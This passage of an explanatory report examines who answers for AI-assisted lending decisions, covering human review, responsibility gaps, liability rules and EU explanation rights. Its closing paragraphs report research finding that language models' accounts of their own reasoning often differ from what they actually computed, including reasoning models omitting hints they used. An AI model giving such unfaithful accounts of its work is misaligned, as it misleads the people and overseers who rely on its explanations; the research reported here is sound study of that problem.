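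Evidence from the courts is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, covers a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, though some would have reached the same decision without it. The review also reports that some judges did better than the algorithm. How often reviewers agree with an AI is therefore a poor measure of oversight, because good and bad reviewers may override it equally often.

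Training and instructions may help reviewers choose better. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. It is unclear why encouragement worked here when a warning failed in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, but officers handling real loans may have had more evidence with which to question the recommendation.

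### Where review does work

A small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang gives its officers that kind of evidence and the time to use it. The company let an AI system decide every application from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought loan officers back, partly to reach a wider range of businesses. The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer and the employee who handled the application then meet the applicant online for about half an hour. The officer makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

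In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The average loan made a profit of 13,153 yuan, about 9 per cent more than the estimated 12,109 yuan it would have made on the AI's terms. The officers lent more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer. But their changes reduced the profit in about 43 per cent of loans.

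The officers added more when their notes recorded things the AI could not easily learn, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why the business had been in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and needed to catch up. Their contribution also fell at peak hours and around public holidays. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's view that capacity depends on workload, though it does not establish the sudden collapse they predict.

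In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Afterwards their notes on borrowers added more value, and personal ties and approval targets did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more. Making reviewers answer for results can improve their incentives without giving them more energy or better judgement.

These officers had far more time than the one with 36 seconds. Each approved an average of 792 loans in the year, or about three per working day, and also handled the applications they refused. An officer holding half-hour meetings could see 12 applicants in six hours, so G was probably below H. Doing the same for 600 applications a day would take 50 officers and 300 hours of meetings daily. That may be affordable for business loans averaging 160,000 yuan, but not for small personal loans, unless the lender meets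 only borderline applicants.

The 9 per cent gain is an estimate, since nobody could observe what borrowers would have done under the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default and would have borrowed in proportion to their credit limit. The data also leave out applicants whom the officers refused, because Chinese law barred the company from keeping their records, so the study cannot show how many good applicants the AI and the officer both turned away. It also measures profit, which an officer could raise while treating some applicants unfairly.

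Still, an officer who has spoken to the applicant, read the file and changed the terms can fairly answer for the decision, even without knowing how the AI reached its recommendation. This kind of sign-off restores responsibility in Matthias's sense, at least for mistakes the officer had a reasonable chance of noticing.

### Blame without control

Reviewers may take the blame for a system even when they have neither the time nor the power to correct it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the system and the organisations behind it. *Flow-by-Flow* summarises this as the operator taking on responsibility "without retaining meaningful control".

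One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, reacted wrongly. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them unprepared.

The loan officer who signs 600 decisions a day could end up in the same position. If one refusal turns out to be unlawful, the officer's name is on it, and the lender can describe the case as an individual lapse. This would not normally remove the lender's liability to the applicant. But the officer could lose a bonus or a job, and managers could wrongly conclude that they need a more careful officer rather than fewer decisions per officer.

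Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, looked at how this feels to the staff concerned. They interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly worked with AI, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. Lee and colleagues found that the AI played three roles:

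- An assistant advises a worker who still makes the decision, such as a radiologist.
- An arbiter makes a decision that a worker has to explain to someone else.
- A manager directs the work, for example by assigning shifts, or makes a recommendation that everyone expects staff to follow.

The five finance workers all dealt with automated underwriting systems that decided applications. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said of customers. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could not explain why. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had not accounted for this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result.

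Lee and colleagues call this pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry". Workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI. The bankers bear accountability rather than liability. They wanted reasons they could pass on and advice on what the customer could change. They also needed a way to reopen a case when they knew something the system did not take into account.

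The study is small, and the workers in each role came almost entirely from one field. All the arbiters were in finance, so their difficulties might come from banking as much as from the AI's role. The researchers did not interview customers or the executives who had chosen the systems. They also did not set out to measure how often workers suffer formal consequences for an AI's mistakes, so the interviews are better evidence that workers face awkward conversations than that they are unfairly dismissed.

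Other people are formally responsible for a system but have no real authority to intervene. At the lender, a policy might name a team leader as responsible for the credit system when only the supplier can change its threshold and only the head of lending can suspend it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) call this "nominal responsibility". It is one of 20 conditions, in nine categories, that they think make accountability impossible unless the arrangement changes. They drew on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI specialists to identify these conditions.

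The evidence for this condition is thin, resting on three passages from the papers and three from the interviews, out of more than 560 that Nguyen and colleagues categorised. These counts do not measure how common the problem is, but a lender can still check its own arrangements by asking the team leader to show how they would stop the system that afternoon.

The table compares four people who might have to answer for a credit decision. More time would help the first, but the second and third need the power to change the result.

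| Person | Can they change the decision? | Can they check it? | Do they have to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who signs 600 decisions a day | Formally, yes | No, with 36 seconds each | Yes, their name is on it |
| Bank worker who explains automated refusals, as in Lee and colleagues | Hardly | Partly, if they know the customer | Yes, to the customer |
| Team leader who is responsible only on paper, as in Nguyen and colleagues | No | Perhaps | Yes, inside the lender |
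| Officer who meets each applicant, as in Chen and colleagues | Yes | Largely | Yes, with written reasons |

### How an AI's advice changes the blame

Even people with the authority to disagree with an AI may take a legal risk by using it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 participants considered hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a patient's brain. They judged the radiologist more culpable if an AI system had detected it. Bernstein warned that this could leave radiologists worse off legally than if they had used no AI.

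These radiologists could see the scan, had the training to interpret it, and made the decision themselves, so they are not obviously moral crumple zones. An AI warning also gave them a reason to look again, so some extra blame may be fair. How much depends on how often the AI raises false alarms, because a radiologist who has dismissed 50 false warnings that week has a better excuse for dismissing a correct one.

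*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty for disagreeing with an AI about treatment. The researchers asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. An AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

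When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated a doctor who accepted the advice higher than one who rejected it. The averages were 5.45 and 4.74 among Americans, 6.03 and 5.31 among the German physicians, and 5.24 and 4.73 among the German public. A doctor who rejected the standard advice had departed from both normal practice and the AI, which may explain the lower scores. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it received statistically equivalent ratings, so agreeing with the AI was never the riskier choice in this scenario.

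In Lee and colleagues' interviews, a recruiting director whose team normally followed an AI's recommendations said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." If a loan officer has to justify every disagreement with the system but never has to justify agreeing, the safest course is to agree, and the officer will catch fewer errors than they could. The lender could reduce this bias by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the officer agreed with the system.

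The order of work can affect blame too. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 mock jurors. In one version, an AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal, and the radiologist then looked at it once and found no bleeding. In the other, the radiologist examined the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and found no bleeding either time. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when they read it twice.

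All three studies used written scenarios. Participants did not hear lawyers or opposing experts, and the mock jurors did not deliberate as a real jury would. The results also come from medicine, where a duty of care is much easier to establish than in lending. They are better evidence of how people assign blame than of what a court would award.

Even so, Penn State's result suggests a way to organise sign-off at the lender. The officer could read the application and record a provisional decision before seeing the score, then explain any change of mind. This would show that the officer had exercised some independent judgement and give the lender a record of cases where the officer and the system disagreed. But the experiment tested only how jurors assign blame, and the radiologist missed the bleeding in both versions. With 36 seconds per application, the officer would soon be recording provisional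 decisions as a formality.

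## Should those who could not see a fault be liable for it?

It would be unfair to blame a loan officer with 36 seconds per application for a refusal that only the supplier could have explained. But even if nobody deserves blame, the applicant bears the loss unless the lender or the supplier pays, and the applicant could see less of the system than either of them. Who should pay is therefore partly separate from who did wrong, although philosophers of AI have written mostly about wrongdoing.

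### Does anyone deserve the blame?

Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. But Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that people lose trust when a system does serious harm and nobody answers for it, and that a corporate fine may not restore that trust. In their example, an autonomous vehicle drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and the victims would want more than a payment from the company.

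In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard denies that the gap exists. As John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), either a human is responsible for the harm and there is no gap, or nobody is responsible and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. On that view, some harm done by machines is like harm from a lightning strike. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* rejects the comparison because somebody chose to switch the machine on.

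In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may exist but asks when they would arise. In one of his examples, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted the vehicle's particular mistake, but she deserves blame for her negligence. A machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice. Those who believe in the gap therefore have to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one.

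The lender may be an example of a responsibility gap. If a printed scorecard took 25 points from everyone who had recently changed jobs, a manager who never noticed would be careless, because she could have read it. With a hosted model, she could run sensible tests and still miss the same pattern, though the refusals would be just as wrong. The gap is narrow because it exists only if nobody was careless in buying, testing or monitoring the system.

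Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps would encourage carelessness, because careless people would still be blameworthy. But he sets aside the problem of many hands, which matters a great deal here. The careless person might be one of dozens at three companies, and the threat of blame has less effect on people who don't expect to be identified.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs partly anticipated this in a footnote. If "gap" implies a problem, he would say that there are no gaps. Much of this dispute is therefore about the meaning of "gap". Königs's more useful point for the lender is that it may be just to make people pay for harm they do not deserve blame for.

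Vallor and Vierkant think the usual focus on knowledge and control is misplaced, since people often lack both. An underwriter may sincerely give a reason for a refusal when hunger or an unnoticed prejudice explains it better. Vallor and Vierkant instead see a gap in vulnerability. People learn to act responsibly partly because those they harm can confront them, but large technical systems keep the two apart. An engineer at the model provider will never have to face the applicant, as an underwriter might. Liability can put pressure on the engineer's employer, though that pressure is financial rather than moral.

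Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

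Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". It applies to anyone who causes or contributes to a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did everything that duty required. At the lender, it could cover the head of lending, the supplier's engineers and the model provider's testers. Each of them remains answerable, however many others are too. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to make everyone answer and arbitrary to single out a few.

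This view explains why the lender owes the applicant an honest conversation even if nobody was careless. It does not settle who should pay, because twenty people can each owe the applicant an answer, but the applicant should recover the loss only once.

### Is choosing the system enough?

Vallor and Vierkant describe a common reply to Matthias, which is that somebody chose to use a system they knew was unpredictable. That person could not have foreseen the particular harm but could have declined to use the system for that job. The usual objection is that if people declined, society would lose the benefits of systems that are safer or more accurate overall.

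The reply works well against a head of lending who compared the system with a readable scorecard and chose the system. But it shows that the head of lending is responsible for taking a risk, which is different from being to blame for each refusal. Suppose the lender's underwriters wrongly turned down 300 of every 10,000 applicants, and the system wrongly turns down 200. Some of those 200 would have got a loan from an underwriter, so they have a complaint. It would still be odd to blame the head of lending for choosing the more accurate option.

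The reply fails for the loan officer, who did not buy the system, cannot switch it off and might be fired for refusing to use it. It is weak when applied to a new manager who inherits the system and needs a year to replace it. It may also fail if the supplier adds a language model to existing scoring software in a routine update, because nobody at the lender decided to use one.

In all these cases the lender itself still chose the supplier, agreed to a contract that allowed such updates, gave the officer the task and kept the profit. The reply is therefore a better argument for holding the organisation liable than for blaming its employees.

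Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps, because machines can relieve people of tragic choices in which every option does serious moral harm. His argument might apply to a hospital with too few beds, but not to the lender. Refusing a sound applicant because they changed jobs is a mistake that somebody could correct.

### Who can prevent the fault most cheaply?

Economists who study law are less interested in blame than in which rule leads people to prevent harm when prevention is worthwhile. A well-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

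Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a fault in the credit system wrongly cancels many borrowers' credit lines, costing them £5 million in total. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. The supplier could prevent this loss for £30,000 a year by testing each new version of the hosted model before using it. The lender cannot run those tests, so it would have to pay people £150,000 a year to recheck decisions. For simplicity, assume that either precaution removes the whole risk, and leave out the model provider.

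Under the Hand rule, the supplier should take its precaution, but the lender need not. A court that considered only the lender's conduct would not find negligence, and borrowers without another legal claim would bear the loss.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing such losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid them at the lowest cost. Here, that party is the supplier. The table shows who takes care if liability does not depend on negligence. Costless bargaining means the companies can make and enforce any deal without spending time or money on it.

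| Who is liable | Without bargaining | With costless bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lender only | Nobody takes care; the lender expects to pay £100,000 a year | The lender pays the supplier to run the tests |
| Supplier only | The supplier spends £30,000 on tests | The supplier runs the tests |
| Both, in equal shares | The supplier runs the tests, because its share of the expected loss is £50,000 | The supplier runs the tests |

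If only the lender is liable and the companies cannot bargain, the lender would rather pay £100,000 on average than spend £150,000 on rechecking. The supplier has nothing to lose, so it doesn't run the tests that could have prevented this expected loss for £30,000. This wastes £70,000 a year.

If bargaining cost nothing, the lender might offer the supplier £65,000 a year to run the tests, leaving each company £35,000 better off. The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that when bargaining is free, the parties will reach the cheapest solution whoever is liable. Liability then affects only who pays for it.

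In practice, bargaining is expensive because the lender can see little of how the system works. The lender has to discover that the tests are possible, estimate the risk and check that the supplier runs the tests it is paid for. If this costs more than £70,000 a year, no deal is worth making. The lender's liability can therefore fail to influence the supplier, the one company that could prevent the fault.

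It also makes the Hand rule hard to use. The supplier's tests are worth their cost if the yearly probability of the fault is above 0.6 per cent, and the lender's rechecking, if it were the only option, would be worth its cost above 3 per cent. If the companies know only that the probability is between 0.5 and 4 per cent, neither can be sure how much to spend.

Shared liability gives the supplier a reason to take care only if its share is large enough, which in this example means more than 30 per cent of the loss. If five companies each bore 20 per cent, the supplier would expect to pay £20,000 and would not spend £30,000 on tests. Some legal systems instead let the claimant recover everything from any one of the liable companies, which can then seek a contribution from the others. If borrowers always sue the lender, and the lender cannot prove what the supplier did, the supplier's real share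 may be close to zero.

The supplier will not always be the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. If the lender ignored the supplier's instructions and used a system built for personal loans to assess businesses, it could easily have avoided the resulting harm by following them. Who should be liable depends on the fault, and without good records nobody may know which fault occurred.

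### How strict liability affects what the lender buys

Making the lender liable for a fault it cannot prevent at a reasonable cost can still reduce harm, because the lender can use the system less or choose one that it understands better. The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care does not pay for any harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to reduce a risky activity. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm and so takes it into account.

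Suppose the opaque system earns the lender £400,000 a year before compensation and causes expected harm of £100,000, while a readable scorecard earns £340,000 and causes expected harm of £20,000. Under negligence, a careful lender pays no compensation in either case, so it chooses the opaque system. Under strict liability, it keeps £300,000 with the opaque system and £320,000 with the scorecard, so it chooses the scorecard, and no court has to decide whether it should have understood the model.

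Strict liability can also discourage systems that do more good than harm. The opaque system might approve people whom the scorecard would turn down, and these borrowers might gain £50,000 a year between them. The opaque system's total benefit after harm would then be £350,000, compared with £320,000 for the scorecard. The lender would still choose the scorecard, because the £50,000 goes to the borrowers.

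Strict liability also has less effect on a company that cannot pay in full. A lender with only £1 million to lose faces an expected payment of £20,000 from the £5 million fault, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. A contractual cap on liability can similarly weaken a supplier's incentive.

### When the enterprise escapes liability

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* raises the opposite worry, that companies will profit from AI without paying for the harm. In its main example, an AI agent screens job applicants and develops discriminatory patterns as it adapts. Nobody can tell whether the bias came from the training data, the employer's settings or the agent's own adaptation. No employee intended to discriminate, and vicarious liability does not cover software, so the employer may escape liability, which the article calls the "enterprise responsibility gap".

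The article accepts that US employers are liable for disparate impact even if a vendor built the tool, and a claimant can win such a case without tracing the bias to its source. Discrimination is therefore not the best example. The worry is more serious in negligence, where the claimant has to connect the loss to a careless act. If a borrower cannot show whether the fault came from the lender's data, the supplier's rules or the hosted model, each company can blame the other two.

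The article proposes placing liability on those who controlled the system's design and deployment, instead of searching for the source of the harm. In high-impact fields, this could mean strict liability for developers and wider liability for the organisations that use their systems. A "safe harbour" would reduce the liability of companies that could show good risk assessment, testing, monitoring and oversight. For widespread but less serious harms, the article suggests no-fault compensation schemes like the one for vaccine injuries in the United States, so victims would not have to prove where the fault arose.

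A generous safe harbour would undo part of what strict liability achieves. In the example above, cutting liability by more than a quarter would make the opaque system more profitable than the scorecard again. If liability were halved, the lender would be left with £350,000 from the opaque system and £330,000 from the scorecard. The safe harbour would still reward good testing, but the lender would no longer have a financial reason to choose the less harmful system.

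Sometimes there may be no enterprise to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach. A court could similarly seize the agent's funds or stop its software. The lender's system does not need such a rule, because identifiable companies sell it, run it and profit from it.

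### Sharing liability according to control

In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Bart Custers, Henning Lahmann and Benjamyn Scott of Leiden University argue that developers, deployers and users shape AI systems together. Several of them have some control over a system, but none has full control. In one example, an autonomous drone swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and crashes into a person on the ground. The drone did what its makers intended, and its operator could not have influenced the manoeuvre. But the companies involved could have planned for such an event, and they benefited from using the drone. Custers and colleagues consider either fact a reason to make the companies share the loss.

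They would presume every participant liable unless it proved that it had no control at all, and proving that it had done nothing would not be enough. A court would then divide the loss according to how much each participant could influence events. A participant that could notice a risk but not fix it might have only a duty to warn the others. For example, if the lender's complaints team noticed that the system was turning down people who had changed jobs, the lender would have to tell the supplier.

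Because each company would pay only its own share, a borrower might have to collect from three companies, and would lose part of the compensation if one went bankrupt. The article accepts that procedures would have to change so that the cost of suing many companies did not keep people from getting justice. It cites the now-withdrawn AI Liability Directive as a step in this direction.

For highly autonomous systems, Custers and colleagues would add fiduciary duties, the demanding duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes to a client or a guardian to a ward. Companies would have to give more weight to the interests of people their systems might harm, and would be liable if they took too little care. These duties fit lenders poorly, because a fiduciary normally has to avoid conflicts of interest and may not profit from the position without consent, whereas a lender earns more when the borrower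 pays a higher rate.

Custers and colleagues concede that companies may resist the extra burden, that innovation may suffer and that the parties will argue over their shares of liability. Some systems may behave so unpredictably that nobody has meaningful control. The most troubling drawback they mention is that companies could avoid learning how a system works so that they can deny having influenced it. They suggest mandatory training, awareness campaigns and clear policies in response. Strict liability deals with this problem more directly, because a company pays the same amount whether or not it knows how the system works.

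Dividing liability fairly, according to each company's degree of control, may also produce the wrong incentives. Suppose a court assigned 40 per cent of the £5 million loss to the model provider, 35 per cent to the lender and 25 per cent to the supplier. The supplier would expect to pay £25,000 a year and would not spend £30,000 on tests unless the other two companies paid it to do so. A court that wanted to prevent the fault would have to assign the supplier a larger share than its degree of control seemed to justify.

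### Too much liability and too little

Making an organisation pay for a fault it could not reasonably have found can be justified if the organisation chose the system and profits from it, or if it can put pressure on the supplier or switch to another system. The justification is weaker if, for example, national law requires a local council to use a particular benefits system and the council cannot negotiate its terms. Holding the council liable would compensate residents, but it would do little to improve the system unless the council could pass the cost to whoever controls it.

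Companies can expect to pay less in compensation than the harm their systems cause, because victims may not know that software caused their loss, may be unable to prove it, or may have lost too little to justify a claim. If only a quarter of the harm leads to compensation, even a supplier that is solely liable for the £5 million fault expects to pay £25,000 a year, and it will skip the tests. It will also skip them if half the harm leads to compensation and it pays half of that.

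The lender could face too much liability for one fault and too little for another. It may have to compensate existing borrowers when a hidden change in the hosted model cancels their credit lines. But wrongly rejected applicants have fewer legal claims, so the lender may pay them nothing, even if it could have found the pattern of wrongful rejections in its own complaints file.

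## How far do records, explanations and audits close the gap?

Explanations and audits depend on records. If an applicant disputes a loan refusal, the lender can't explain the result or ask an outsider to check it until it has established what its system did at the time.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The requirement applies to credit systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

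Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for credit systems, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. So a supplier might argue that the score, the time and any error messages are enough, and a regulator could reply that Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

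Article 13 requires the supplier to give the lender instructions for use that describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The instructions describe the system in general and do not explain individual decisions.

Article 19 requires the supplier to keep logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the lender, and regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with their other financial-services records (European Commission). But each company has to keep only the logs under its control. A lender that uses a hosted system may control almost none of them, and the model provider's server records may fall outside both articles.

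Six months is long enough to answer an applicant who asks promptly, since the GDPR normally gives companies a month to respond, but a legal dispute can last much longer. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to her data protection regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. The GDPR also limits how long companies may hold personal data, so the lender cannot keep everything indefinitely. It could justify keeping each entry until the time limit for claims has passed, and longer if the applicant complains.

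### A log entry that would be enough

The table shows an entry that would let the lender reconstruct the refusal, covering the items it was missing earlier. The values are invented.

| Field | Entry for this refusal | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number and time | 48213, 14 October, 10:42:07 | Which updates had already taken effect |
| Application | Copy as the applicant submitted it | Whether the applicant or the lender made a mistake |
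| Credit reference data | Copy of the agency's reply | Whether the agency's data was wrong that day |
| Description sent to the model | Full text | Whether the software misdescribed the applicant |
| Credit policy | Version 7, with the passages retrieved | Whether the software used the right policy |
| Prompt | Full text and version number | What the supplier told the model to do |
| Model and settings | Exact version, randomness setting and the model provider's request number | Which model answered, and where its provider can find its own record |
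| Model's output | A rating worth 632 points, with any written reasoning | What the model contributed |
| Supplier's rules | Rule 14, less than a year in current job: minus 20 | What the rules contributed |
| Score and threshold | 612 and 620 | How close the decision was |
| Human review | Officer 17 had the file open for 36 seconds and confirmed the refusal | Whether anyone had time to check |
| Tests of changed inputs | With three years in the job: about 640 | What would have changed the result |
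| Refusal letter | Copy as the lender sent it | Whether the stated reason matches the record |

From this entry, the lender could see that the applicant was above the threshold until the supplier's rule took off 20 points, and it could challenge that rule without understanding the model. The test in the second-to-last row shows that a longer time in the job would have added 28 points. Avoiding the rule accounts for 20 of those points. The other eight would have come from the model's rating, and the entry does not record why.

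The supplier may not want to hand over its prompt or rules. It could keep them and send the lender a cryptographic digest of each one, a short code computed from the contents. If anyone later edited the text, it would no longer match the digest. The lender could not read the rule, but a court that obtained it could check that the supplier had not changed it since the refusal.

Storage costs little. At 50 kilobytes an entry, 600 decisions a day would take up about 11 gigabytes a year. The larger costs are the engineering work, the negotiations with the supplier and the security needed to protect detailed financial records about every applicant.

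Even a complete log cannot show whether the refusal was a mistake, because the lender never made the loan and so will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. To find a pattern, the lender would have to compare thousands of entries, and to test for discrimination by ethnicity it might need data that it does not collect. A log also cannot restore a retired model or record what a loan officer does in a public chatbot.

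### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits making decisions that significantly affect a person solely by automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

SCHUFA told the applicant her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. In *C-634/21* (2023), the CJEU treated the score itself as an automated decision because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce the score lawfully.

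This ruling may not help the lender. SCHUFA chose its own scoring method, so it was a controller with its own duties to the people it scored. If the lender's supplier only processes applications on the lender's instructions, the lender is probably the controller for the score as well. The lender must then explain the score without being able to see how it was produced, although the GDPR requires the supplier's contract to include help with requests for an explanation.

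A later case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

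In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained itself properly, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling did nothing. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

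The CJEU held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be clear enough, and the complexity of the system did not relieve the agency of this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

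Austrian law normally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The supplier might therefore have to show Rule 14 to a judge, even if the applicant never reads it. This helps only if someone recorded the material and the judge can assess it, perhaps with an expert's help.

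Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even when a decision is only partly automated, so the lender could not avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal.

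BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls for these explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists an exception for cases where EU law already provides the right. Rejected borrowers may already have such a right under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. For this reason, an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, written shortly before the AI Act's adoption, questioned how much Article 86 adds, though it concluded the right could still be useful.

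It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the postponement to December 2027 covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, but the European Commission's *Article 86* places this right in Chapter IX. Applicants could argue that the right has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. A lender could answer that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so the right cannot apply until they do.

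The GDPR rights might also weaken. The campaign group Liberties warns that a proposed reform would make it harder for people to obtain the data companies hold about them. Legance (2026) reported in May that negotiations had stalled.

### Does the explanation match what the model did?

The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without opening the "black box". The loan applicant might be told, "If you had been in your job for three years, we would have approved your application." The lender can test that statement without looking inside the model.

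An account of the model's actual computation would describe how the text about the applicant's job passed through the network's layers and lowered the rating. The same counterfactual could be true of very different computations. The model might treat short employment as a risk in itself, or it might have linked recent job changes with age. The applicant needs only the counterfactual to know what to contest, but a court deciding whether the lender discriminated might want to know whether the model made the link with age.

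Several counterfactuals can be true at once. An extra £3,000 of income might also have got the applicant over the threshold, and a lender worried about Rule 14 could mention only the income. To prevent this, the supplier could run a fixed set of tests at the time of each refusal, while the same model is still available, and record the results in the log. Testing ten changes five times each, to allow for random variation, would take 50 extra requests to the model.

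Other methods give each input a share of the credit or blame for a score. Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular methods often explain the same prediction differently, and that people who use them settle the differences with improvised rules. A lender could choose the method that gives the most convenient reason.

Asking a language model how it reached an answer can mislead, even when the answer is right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal pathways estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Its explanation of how it got 95 was the method children learn at school, carrying the one, which did not match what the researchers found inside the network.

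In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

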